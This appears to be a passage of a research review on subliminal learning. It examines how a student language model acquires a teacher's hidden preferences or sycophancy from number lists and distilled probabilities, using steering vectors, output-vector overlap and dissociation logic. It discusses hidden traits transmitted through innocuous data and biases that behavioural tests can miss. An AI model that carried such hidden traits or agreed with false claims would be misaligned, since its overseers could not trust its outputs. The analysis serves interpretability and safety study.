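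INLP can also remove much more than the property it targets. To remove grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional states. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than INLP in two of them. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages. LEACE, from the 2023 paper *LEACE*, removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the states as little as possible. After the removal of grammatical relations, word accuracy was 8.7% with INLP, 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE. Measured by the drop in accuracy, the property's apparent importance thus fell from about 85 percentage points to 15 or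 7.

Both gentler methods did more damage than random removal, but random removal is a weak control. On average, 41 random directions out of 768 hold about 5% of the variance, while directions between class averages may hold much more. A fairer control draws random directions from the model's pattern of variation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used such a control to study whether models use cues in their prompts, and a control direction had a larger effect than the real one.

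A removal test can also miss a property that the model uses, because backup components like those in GPT-2 can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these components by removing the main ones and checking which others then become important. For a similar reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to removal when several features carry the same behaviour. Steering adds a signal that can have an effect even when the model has other copies of the information, though it may also push the hidden state outside its normal range.

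## How one mechanism can use both fixed vectors and context

In Velmurugan's experiments, cosines between output vectors predicted little of the owl effect, while the hidden state at the answer position controlled it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the output vectors hardly matter. An animal's logit still changes between two prompts by the product of both factors:

change in z_a = u_a · Δh, with Δh = N(h′) − N(h).

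The context determines the hidden state's movement, Δh, and the fixed vector u_a determines how that movement changes the animal's logit. The owl's logit stays the same if Δh is zero, whatever u_owl is, or if Δh is perpendicular to u_owl, however far the state moves. Because the change in the logit is the dot product of Δh and u_a, it can't sensibly be divided into a share for each.

One can ask instead which part of the owl's vector the movement acts on. Split that vector into a part along the number's vector and a remainder w that is perpendicular to it:

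u_owl = c u_087 + w, with c = (u_owl · u_087) / |u_087|².

The change in the owl's logit then has two terms:

change in z_owl = c × (change in z_087) + w · Δh.

The token entanglement hypothesis describes the first term. The second term covers any movement that favours the owl without involving the vector for "087".

### Two ways to gain 0.6

Suppose u_087 is (1, 0, 0) and u_owl is (0.2, 1, 0), so that c is 0.2 and w is (0, 1, 0). The table shows three movements that a prompt about 087 might cause. Removing the overlap means replacing the owl's vector with w.

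| | Case A | Case B | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δh | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (1.5, 0.3, 0) |
| Change in the logit of "087" | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change in the logit of "owl" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with the overlap removed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The owl token's logit rises by 0.6 every time, which multiplies its odds relative to any token with an unchanged logit by about 1.8. The whole increase depends on the overlap in case A, but none of it does in case B.

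The cosine between the two vectors is 0.196 in all three columns, so it doesn't distinguish the cases. Patching the final state doesn't distinguish them either. Copying that state from the 087 run into a neutral run transfers all of Δh, which raises the owl's logit by 0.6 in every case. A high donor coefficient can therefore occur with or without token entanglement. Measuring the logit of "087" does distinguish the cases, and so does editing the owl's vector.

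Both cases need both factors. In case A, the layers must first turn the prompt into a movement along the vector for "087". In case B, the movement would have no effect if the owl's vector had a 0 in its second entry. The cases differ in whether the result depends on the number's output vector.

In a real model, one should first centre the output vectors and measure each logit relative to the average token, because adding the same vector to every output vector changes c without changing any probability. Removing the overlap also changes the owl's score before any number appears. If the neutral state is (2, 1, 0), the owl's logit falls from 1.4 to 1. One therefore has to compare the rise between prompts before and after the edit, not just the final score.

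### Learning a word that is missing from the training targets

Madl made this kind of edit in models that had learned a preference in training. Most of the work used Pythia-410M, which has separate input and output matrices, so editing a word's output vector doesn't change how the model processes that word in a prompt.

Madl first trained a teacher to give one word, such as "seven" or "owl", a high probability. Madl then trained a student, starting from the same base model, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities after strings of random tokens. This comparison left out the chosen word, so the training never directly rewarded the student for predicting it. On neutral prompts, the student's probability for the word still rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 across five teachers.

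The formula suggests how this could happen. Let q_j be the teacher's probability for token j and p_j the student's, both rescaled to exclude "seven". At the final state, the training loss pushes N(h) in the direction

Σ_j (q_j − p_j) u_j,

where the sum leaves out "seven". A small push of size η changes the logit of "seven" by

η Σ_j (q_j − p_j) (u_seven · u_j).

Suppose the teacher's probability is 0.1 higher than the student's for "eight" and 0.1 lower for "tree". If the vector for "seven" has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "eight" and 0.1 with the vector for "tree", the logit of "seven" rises by η(0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.04η. This is case A, with "eight" in place of 087.

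The tokens that rose most in Madl's students are consistent with this explanation. For "seven", they were "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl", they included "eagle". Across all the other tokens, the rise in a token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with its similarity to "seven".

But the calculation does not rule out case B, because training moves the final state only by changing weights. A weight change that pushes the state towards "eight" might also move it along the part of the "seven" vector that no other number word shares. Removing the overlap would then leave much of the gain in place.

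Madl edited the word's output vector by removing its components along the vectors of the word's closest neighbours. The table gives the student's probability for the word after this edit and after several other interventions in Pythia-410M.

| Intervention | Probability of the left-out word |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Remove the overlap with close neighbours | below 0.001 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | about 0.5 |
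| Keep the output matrix frozen during training | 0.54 |
| Also leave out the 5, 20 or 100 closest neighbours | 0.33, 0.21, 0.03 |
| Also leave out random tokens of similar frequency | 0.49 |
| Use no teacher, and raise only the neighbours' targets by a total of 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Use no teacher, and raise random tokens' targets by the same amount | at most 0.0002 |

The first edit removes almost all of the preference, and the model still predicts ordinary text as well as before. A student whose training included the word still gives it a probability of 0.93 after the edit. The formula can explain this contrast, because training on the word pushes the state along the word's whole output vector, and the edit leaves w in place.

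As in amnesic probing, removing random directions is a weak control, because it removes much less of the word's vector than removing the neighbours' directions does. Madl accepts that the edit also shortens the word's vector, which could make the word less competitive for reasons unrelated to the overlap. A better control would remove an equally large part of the vector in some other direction.

The interventions that leave the word's vector alone are more convincing for this reason. When Madl also left the closest neighbours out of the training, the preference shrank as more of them were omitted. When Madl raised only the neighbours' targets, the student acquired some of the preference without any teacher that had it. That preference was much weaker than the original, so an artificial boost may be a crude substitute for a teacher's full pattern of probabilities. A version that kept the teacher's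 own logits for the neighbours and used the base model's logits for everything else reached 0.44, compared with 0.49 for the full teacher.

Freezing the output matrix shows that training doesn't need to change any output vector, so the change in Δh is enough. But the frozen vectors still determine which words benefit from that change.

Madl also held Δh constant and varied the output vector. After training one student, Madl scored the left-out word with 27 substitute output vectors whose overlap with the neighbours was known in advance. The rise in logit had a rank correlation of 0.73 with this overlap and was close to zero for vectors with no overlap. At the highest overlaps the word's probability fell again, because the probability was split between the word and its nearly indistinguishable neighbours.

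The main edit gave the same result in Pythia-6.9B, where the probability fell from 0.54 to less than one in a million, although Madl tested only one word at that size.

### What the 99.5% means

Madl then asked whether one direction could account for all the changes in the student's logits. For six words, Madl took the average movement of the student's hidden state and computed its dot product with every token's output vector. These dot products explained 99.5% of the variance in how much the tokens' logits rose.

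The 99.5% figure mainly confirms that the output vectors barely changed during training. If they stay fixed, the average rise in a token's logit equals its output vector times the average Δh, however the state moved on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts move the state by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1). The average movement, (1, 0), reproduces every token's average rise exactly, although no prompt moved the state in that direction. Showing that one direction is enough would require predicting the rises on individual prompts.

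The average movement was less certain to favour tokens similar to the left-out word, but it did, with a rank correlation of 0.39, about the same as for the observed rises.

Madl concludes that the steering-direction and entanglement accounts describe one mechanism. The two accounts correspond to the two factors of u · Δh. The steering account describes Δh, the direction in which training moves the student, and the entanglement account uses u to explain why that movement raises the logit of a word missing from the targets.

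This seems right for Madl's words, but the evidence for it comes from the interventions, not the 99.5%. Case B also has a direction that raises the owl's logit, and entanglement plays no part in it, so finding a steering direction is not enough to show that the two accounts coincide.

### Subliminal learning as steering vector distillation

Blank and colleagues use hidden states to compute a teacher vector and a student vector. The teacher vector is the average hidden state under a system message about loving cats minus the average under a neutral message, measured at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The student vector is the trained student's average hidden state minus the original model's, both under a neutral message. During training, the student vector became closely aligned with the teacher vector. For a student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher, the cosine between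 the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

They then added the student vector to the original model, which made it name the animal much more often without any training. Resetting the trained student's component along this vector to its original value removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher vector while the cat-loving teacher was writing its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost no preference. Lists from a model given the teacher vector but no message about cats did pass on the preference.

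Another measurement shows how the lists could carry this information. Adding the teacher vector to the original model's hidden states at a single position lowered its loss per token on a cat-loving teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682. That is about a third of the reduction from putting the message about cats in the context. Learning the vector therefore lowers a student's training loss, even though the lists contain only numbers.

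The same vector can affect digits in one context and cats in another because later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt. Suppose these layers turn it into a change in the final hidden state of (2, 0, 0) after a request for numbers and (0, 2, 0) after a question about animals. If the output vectors for a digit and for "cat" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the digit's logit rises by 2 in the first context and the logit for "cat" rises by 2 in the second. Learning from the digits would then make the model prefer cats even though the two output vectors are perpendicular. The later layers would link digits to cats without any token entanglement.

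Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. The students learned those directions too, but showed no recognisable trait. This supports their explanation that only some preferences transfer because the student can learn a direction that doesn't affect its answer about animals.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, provide a cleaner test because they chose the vector themselves. They trained a steering vector to produce a target answer, added it to the teacher over a range of layers, and trained students on the teacher's numbers. The students' hidden states shifted along the same vector, mostly at the layers where the teacher was steered. When they started the steering at a later layer, the students' shift also peaked later, and subtracting the vector instead of adding it generally reversed the shift. This is strong evidence that training can copy a steering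 vector, but it can't show how well a single vector describes a teacher that has only a system message.

Blank and colleagues found that transfer required low-rank adapters and an adaptive optimiser, which scales the update for each weight separately. But Morgulis and Hewitt also obtained transfer with plain gradient descent and when they trained all the weights. The choice of optimiser and the use of adapters may matter mainly when the signal in the data is weak.

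Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, apply a similar formula to whole responses. They approximate the log probability of a response as the dot product of one vector for the system message and another for the prompt and response together. How much a single example favoured the trait only weakly predicted how far one training step on it would move the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). The relationship was much stronger for groups of examples over 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Averaging over a group removes noise, which could explain the increase, but a weak, consistent push would also accumulate this way. Liu and colleagues fit their vectors to a table of log probabilities, so their formula doesn't show whether the link is in the model's output vectors or in its layers.

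A single vector doesn't capture everything that students learn. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing the vector did not fully eliminate the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a larger gap for abilities. On a numerical task, an optimised steering vector did about as well as the trained student on whole-number inputs, but it did worse than always guessing the average on inputs between whole numbers. On a letter-counting task, the student had 11.1% accuracy on counts that the teacher's training had not included, and the vector had 0%.

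### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, what the student learns comes from a change in its hidden states, and the output vectors don't need to change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) supports this with a comparison in which training only the input vectors produced stronger transfer than the standard method, while training only the output matrix, which has the same number of parameters, had no comparable effect.

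The output matrix can be essential even if training never changes it. Chauhan and Shah show this in a small student network that learns to recognise digits from a teacher network's responses to random noise. Freezing the student's output layer lowered its accuracy only from 42% to 38%. In separate runs, replacing that layer before training with new random weights, which no longer fit the teacher's, lowered accuracy from 64% to 9%, which is about chance.

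The accounts differ over what connects the training data to the trait. In Madl's experiments, the connection is the overlap between output vectors, and removing the overlap removes the preference. Blank and colleagues add and remove vectors at earlier layers, so their results are compatible with case A, case B or a mixture at the output. They object to token entanglement because a cat-loving student never names the cat as its least favourite animal. This also counts against a constant steering direction at the last layer. A vector added earlier can avoid the problem, because later layers can respond to the word "least".

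In Llama and OLMo, however, steering too strongly made the model name the animal even when asked for its least favourite. Blank and colleagues therefore chose strengths at which this happened less than 10% of the time. The learned shift also depends on the system message, as Nief and colleagues found for wolves.

Madl measured a simpler effect, a general rise in one word's probability on neutral prompts. A constant shift towards number words is enough to produce that rise. Such a shift may not be enough to produce a trait that depends on the question, and Madl found that sycophancy hardly relies on overlap between output vectors.

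The clearest empirical disagreement is about transfer between models. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of several sizes on lists from a 7B teacher with a preference for cats. The 7B students named the cat 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training, while the rates for the other sizes changed by at most four percentage points. In Madl's experiments, a Pythia teacher passed its preference to a separately trained model, RedPajama-3B, as effectively as to a copy of itself (0.58 for RedPajama-3B and 0.53 for the copy).

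The difference probably comes from the training signal. Any model trained on ordinary English will have similar output vectors for "seven" and "eight", so the same neighbours can pass on the preference in both models. Madl found that two separately trained versions of Pythia shared most of a word's 40 closest neighbours. The digits that a Qwen model with a preference for cats tends to write are more likely to reflect quirks of that model, and there is no reason to expect another model to associate them with cats.

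Madl also tried training data closer to the original experiments. A teacher that preferred a particular digit wrote lists of numbers, and the student trained on them with that digit excluded from its targets. The student's probability for the digit rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and fell back to zero when Madl removed the overlap with other number tokens. The effect is small, and Madl accepts that divergence tokens may account for most of the transfer. Because the trait was itself a digit, it was naturally close to the number tokens that transmitted it, so the experiment doesn't test whether numbers can transmit a preference for an animal through overlapping output vectors.

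### What does not carry over to prompting

Madl's students needed the overlap because their training did not directly move the hidden state along the part of the word's vector that is unique to that word. Prompting doesn't have this restriction, since a frozen model given "You love 087" can move the state in any direction its layers can produce, including w. The overlap could therefore be necessary in Madl's experiments but irrelevant to the owl effect.

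The token pairs are also very different. Unlike "owl" and "087", "seven" and "eight" occur in similar text, which gives them similar output vectors. Madl's results show what a large overlap can do, but not that the overlap between "owl" and "087" is large enough to have the same effect.

The teacher vector is closer to the prompting experiment because it measures the effect of a system message on a frozen model. But that message names the animal. Nobody has shown that a message about 087 moves the hidden state in the same direction as a message about owls. One could compare the two shifts, then remove the owl direction from the 087 run to see whether the owl's score falls back.

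Measurements of prompting may also be poor predictors of training results. Across 16 animals, Velmurugan found a rank correlation of only 0.111 between how early the copied state gained control in the frozen model and how well the preference transferred to students.

Splitting the owl's gain into its two terms would test the owl effect more directly. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output matrices, so editing the owl's output vector changes none of the model's hidden states. A researcher could save the final states after a neutral prompt and after each number prompt, then compute both terms with a few dot products. The test should also include the vectors of other numbers, since a prompt about 087 may raise several of them at once.

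Velmurugan's correlation of 0.188 can't replace this test, because the first term is c times the rise in the number's own logit. Two numbers with the same cosine to "owl" could have very different effects if one prompt raises its number's logit by 10 and the other by 1. A low correlation between cosine and effect would fit case B, but it could also arise in case A if the logit rise varied a lot between numbers.

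## When a dissociation is evidence of two mechanisms

From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the cosine between output vectors becomes a worse predictor of which numbers favour an animal, while the hidden state at the answer position begins to determine the answer earlier. This could be evidence that the fixed vectors and the hidden state belong to separate mechanisms, and that larger models rely more on the hidden state. Psychologists have long inferred separate mechanisms in the mind from similar dissociations, mostly in people with brain damage, and their debates show where the inference can go wrong.

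### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, a change affects one ability and leaves another intact. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run. Both depend on the knee, but running puts more strain on it, so the dissociation doesn't show that walking and running use different parts of the body.

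In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, which might only mean that sight is more vulnerable. If damage elsewhere in the brain impaired touch but not sight, a difference in vulnerability alone could not explain both cases. Teuber called this combination a double dissociation and described it as what one needs for conclusive proof. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that it is never proof. Researchers infer separate components because they explain the pattern better than the known alternatives, so a new alternative can weaken the inference.

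Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, provided such an alternative for patients who struggle more with abstract words than with concrete ones, and for others who show the opposite pattern. Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that worked out words' meanings from their spelling. The network had no separate components for the two kinds of word, but damage could still produce either deficit. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, this happened because concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the connections among the meaning units and depended less on the connections from spelling. Damage to the connections from spelling therefore mostly hurt abstract words, while damage to those among the meaning units mostly hurt concrete words.

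Individual networks could differ from this average. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most of the 100 copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the opposite deficit. A researcher who picked one copy with each deficit would have a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, similarly attribute the double dissociations in their own network to the two tails of a bell curve.

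The average results are more informative. When Malharin and colleagues damaged the connections among the meaning units instead, the network showed deficits only for concrete words. They interpret this as a partial division of labour that the network developed during training. A double dissociation can therefore reflect a real difference in how two tasks use a system, even if neither task has its own mechanism.

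### Reversed association

A single variable can also produce a double dissociation if it improves one score and worsens the other. Consider three imaginary typists:

| Typist | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 99% |
| B | 70 | 92% |
| C | 50 | 88% |

Typist A is more accurate than typist B, and B is faster than A. A difference in care could explain both results, since more care makes typing slower and more accurate. But typist C is slower and less accurate than B, which a difference in care cannot explain. C must differ in some other way, perhaps by being tired.

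Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, call this pattern a reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. The scores rise together over part of the range and move in opposite directions over another part. When the typists are ordered by speed, their accuracy falls from 99% to 88% and then rises to 92%.

The argument assumes that a score never changes direction as the process behind it increases. Suppose one process p determines both scores, so that t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p). Under this assumption, t₂ must either always rise or always fall as t₁ rises. State-trace analysis tests this by plotting one score against the other across many conditions. As *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains, a single process restricts the points to one straight or curved line. *Evidence for a multidimensional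 account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many well-known dissociations disappear under this test, because they depended on assuming that scores are proportional to the underlying process.

Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, defend the ordinary double dissociation when researchers know which way each measure should move. They study images that people barely see but that still speed up or slow down their responses. Greater awareness of an image should not make people worse at identifying it, so if they become worse while the image's effect on their responses grows, awareness cannot explain both changes. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, agree that if researchers assume in advance that both scores rise with a single process, one case of the scores moving in opposite directions is enough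 to reject a single-process explanation.

### What the two Llama models differ in

To infer two mechanisms from a dissociation, one needs four premises:

1. The measurements track different things.
2. Each is sensitive enough to register a change in what it tracks.
3. The same change moved them differently.
4. No single process would have moved them in that way.

Velmurugan's comparison of the two Llama models gives three results to test them on.

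| Measurement | What it asks | 8B | 70B | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of cosine with the animal's score | Which numbers favour the animal? | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
| Area under the readability curve | How early can the output vectors recover the score? | 0.259 | 0.269 | +0.010 (−0.028 to +0.045) |
| Area under the donor curve | How early does the copied state decide the answer? | 0.254 | 0.540 | +0.286 (+0.272 to +0.300) |

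The measurements clearly track different things, so a result on one is weak evidence against an explanation based on the other. Suppose a model's owl effect came entirely from overlap between the vectors for "owl" and "087". Its donor curve would still rise from 0 to 1, because information about the number has to reach the answer position at some depth. The curve could rise early or late, so an early rise is not evidence against overlap.

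Schmidt and colleagues compare an insensitive measure to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks, so that the air pressure can change without the needle moving. The fixed-head readout can also miss a change, as it did for about six layers when Qwen3-4B did addition. If information about the number arrives earlier in the 70B model but doesn't match the format of the output vectors until late in the network, the donor curve will shift without a shift in the readability curve.

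Velmurugan calls the change in readability "unresolved" because its interval includes zero, and states that this does not mean equivalence. Showing equivalence would require deciding beforehand how large a change counts as negligible. With a limit of 0.05 in either direction, the result for all 1,110 numbers would pass, but the result for the 256 numbers used in patching would not, since its interval extends to 0.072. The area for readability did rise by much less than the area for control, whose interval starts at 0.272, but this comparison is rough because one area averages correlations and the other averages regression coefficients.

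The premise that the same change moved both measurements is also doubtful. Davies writes that researchers who study brain-damaged patients assume that healthy people's minds have the same basic structure, and that damage removes parts of it without adding new ones. Nothing similar holds for the two Llama models, because the 8B model is not the 70B model with parts removed. They differ in depth, hidden size and weights, and any of these differences could affect either measurement.

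Control might come earlier in the 70B model, in relative depth, only because that model has more layers. Velmurugan's measurements are consistent with the donor coefficient passing 0.5 at layer 22 in both models, which is 69% of the way through the smaller model and 28% of the way through the 70B model.

Velmurugan also reports that 14 of the 18 animals show both a weaker correlation with cosine and stronger donor control. Donor control rose for all 18 animals, so the 14 are just those whose correlation with cosine fell, and the combined count adds nothing to the separate results. It would be more useful to check whether the animals with the largest fall in correlation also had the largest rise in donor control.

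### One variable could explain both changes

Two models give only two points on a state-trace plot, and a line that only rises or only falls can always connect them. The comparison could rule out a single process only if theory had predicted which way each measurement would move, but the token entanglement hypothesis makes no prediction about the depth at which the hidden state gains control.

A small invented model shows how one variable could produce all three results. Suppose information about the number reaches the answer position all at once, with a share e of the layers still to run. The donor coefficient then jumps from 0 to 1 at that depth, and the area under its curve is about e. Suppose also that the remaining layers apply learned associations between numbers and animals, which are unrelated to cosine and have more influence when a larger share of the layers remains. The effect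 of a number on an animal is then

effect = c + 20ew,

where c is the cosine between their output vectors and w is the learned association, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between cosine and effect is

1 / √(1 + (20e)²).

This correlation is 0.20 with e = 0.25, the value the donor area suggests for the 8B model, and 0.09 with e = 0.54, the value it suggests for the 70B model. Velmurugan measured 0.188 and 0.108. If both models also convert the answer to the format of the output vectors about three-quarters of the way through, the readability curve does not shift.

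The constant 20 comes from fitting the 8B result, and there is no evidence that Llama works like this. But the example roughly matches the data with one mechanism and one variable.

Testing more models would help. Velmurugan also used Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for descriptive comparisons, and patching them in the same way would add two points to the plot. In the invented model, a larger donor area always goes with a weaker correlation between cosine and effect. If both rose together between two models, that reversed association would rule out this explanation. *Interactions of working and long-term memory* notes that state-trace analysis needs at least two independent variables, so one would also want to vary something besides size, such as the wording of the prompt or the amount of instruction tuning.

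Even a reversed association would leave one possibility open. Kadlec and van Rooij consider two processes that are not independent, because one determines the other:

t₁ = p₁ + p₂, with p₂ = −p₁².

As p₁ increases from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, t₁ goes from 0.19 to 0.25 to 0. If the other score is p₁ itself, both scores rise at first, and then t₁ falls while the other keeps rising, even though p₁ alone determines both. In language models, size could act like p₁, strengthening one part of the network and weakening another. The models would then have two processes, but neither would vary independently of the other.

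Velmurugan's main conclusion is that fixed geometry, readability and the timing of control are distinct properties of the prompting effect, which is a more modest claim than that there are two mechanisms. Velmurugan adds that the results do not identify the attention head, neurons or algorithm responsible, and that one pair of Llama models cannot establish a general law about size. This is a fair reading of the data, and it means that a researcher who has measured only one of the three properties can't assume anything about the others.

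The low correlation in the 8B model is evidence that raw cosine similarity between output vectors is not the whole explanation. Velmurugan also argues that if similarity between these vectors were the whole explanation, it should not become less predictive as donor control grows stronger. This argument is weaker because similarity's predictive power and donor control need not rise together.

### Masking the neighbours of a token

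Madl's experiments on subliminal learning have a stronger design, because they remove one proposed cause and measure the effect on two traits. When Madl left a word and its 100 closest neighbours out of the training targets, a student model's preference for the word fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Madl then tried the same intervention on sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true.

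The teacher, based on the instruction-tuned model Gemma-3-1B, learned to agree with claims but to answer neutrally otherwise. The student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities after prompts that contained claims, but Madl left out the tokens that directly express agreement or correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's increase in agreement with false claims. It had not simply become more likely to say "yes", since these tokens had a probability of only 0.06 after neutral factual prompts. When Madl also left out the tokens' closest neighbours, the figure fell only to 59%.

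The intervention therefore removed about 94% of the token preference and 6% of the sycophancy. This is much better evidence than the Llama comparison because Madl changed a specific part of the training signal, had a reason to expect the token preference to disappear, and found that leaving out random tokens of similar frequency had no effect on that preference.

The contrast still has weaknesses. The result for the token preference comes from Pythia-410M, so the two results differ in model as well as trait, and the result for sycophancy rests on about 20 facts. The neighbours may also matter more in full replies than in next-token scores. When a separate model judged replies from Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B students, those trained without the neighbours showed 43% and 65% of the teacher's sycophancy, compared with 57% and 82% for students whose output matrix stayed frozen.

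It is also only a single dissociation. Both traits could depend on the same mechanism, with sycophancy harder to disrupt, perhaps because many more tokens can transmit it. Madl tested this by leaving out up to 1,000 of the tokens that best predicted agreement or disagreement, together with their neighbours, and the sycophancy remained. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In another one-sided result, storing the student's weights in a less precise 16-bit format during training cut the token preference from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia but hardly affected sycophancy in Gemma.

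A double dissociation would need an intervention that removes sycophancy and spares the token preference. None of the ten tests that Madl compares does this. When Madl combined the trained student's layers with the original output matrix, the sycophancy remained, while the reverse combination had almost none. This shows that the learned change is in the layers. But the token preference also survives in the first combination, at 0.48, so Madl accepts that this swap cannot separate the two traits.

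One candidate is starting the student from a different model. Token preferences passed from Pythia to the separately trained RedPajama-3B without loss. If sycophancy passed only between models with the same starting weights, the two results would be a double dissociation, and sturdiness could not explain both.

A similar test for the owl effect could use one model and many pairs of numbers and animals. Removing the overlap between output vectors might eliminate the effect for some pairs, while disabling certain attention heads might eliminate it only for the others. To avoid the problem of picking from the tails, a researcher would have to sort the pairs using one set of prompts and test them on another. If the same split appeared on the second set, it would be good evidence that numbers can influence the model's choice of animal through two mechanisms.

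### A steerable bias without the behaviour

Dissociations can also appear between a model's internal states and its behaviour. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passes to students based on eight instruction-tuned models. The preference appeared in the answers of seven, with shifts ranging from below 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. The eighth, Phi-3-medium, did not choose the letter more often, although its hidden states contained a clear direction for the bias and steering along that direction worked.

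This differs from the failed steering experiments on Pythia, in which a property was readable but pushing along the probe's direction had no effect. In Phi-3-medium, the direction can influence the answer but does not seem to do so in normal use.

The learned shift may simply be too small to detect, which would explain the dissociation without a separate mechanism. Suppose the favoured letter trails the correct one by 5 logits and the other letters have negligible probability, so the favoured letter has a probability of 0.7%. If the student learned a shift of 1 logit, that probability would rise to 1.8%, a change that a test could easily miss. Steering along the same direction hard enough to add another 5 logits would then raise it to 73%. Comparing the size of the learned shift with the strength of the steering would help to decide between these explanations.

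Blank and colleagues found an apparent dissociation that disappeared when the student trained for longer. Their vector for peacocks steered Qwen effectively, but a student trained for two passes through a peacock-loving teacher's lists did not acquire the preference. After ten passes, the student showed the preference at a rate similar to that from steering.

The study of answer letters sorts its eight models into five patterns. With so few models per pattern, some patterns may be quirks of individual models, like the unusual copies in Malharin and colleagues' experiment. But the practical conclusion of the answer-letter study doesn't depend on the number of mechanisms. If a model can have a bias that doesn't affect its answers in a test, testing its answers is not enough to show that it has no bias.

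### Predicting which preferences transfer

Velmurugan set a criterion for success in advance, then compared predictors of subliminal learning using the results that Blank and colleagues had released for 16 animal preferences. The intervals below are rough and come from a standard approximation for correlations among 16 cases.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with student transfer | Approximate 95% interval |
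|---|---|---|
| Similarity of output vectors | 0.562 | 0.09 to 0.83 |
| Area under the donor curve | 0.111 | −0.41 to 0.58 |
| Steering with the teacher vector | 0.768 | 0.44 to 0.92 |

After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.078 for similarity and 0.687 for donor control, so neither met the criterion. Steering probably predicts transfer better than donor control does. Similarity's rank is much less certain because its interval overlaps heavily with the other two.

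The estimates suggest that the fixed vectors are a better predictor of which animals will transfer than the timing of donor control. This might count against the view that the timing reflects the real mechanism and the fixed vectors are a side issue. But the depth at which information about a number reaches the answer position is probably much the same for every animal, and a measurement that barely varies between animals can't predict which of them will transfer.

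As a follow-up, Velmurugan proposes training student models with several teachers and random seeds, then testing fixed geometry, readability and donor control as separate predictors.
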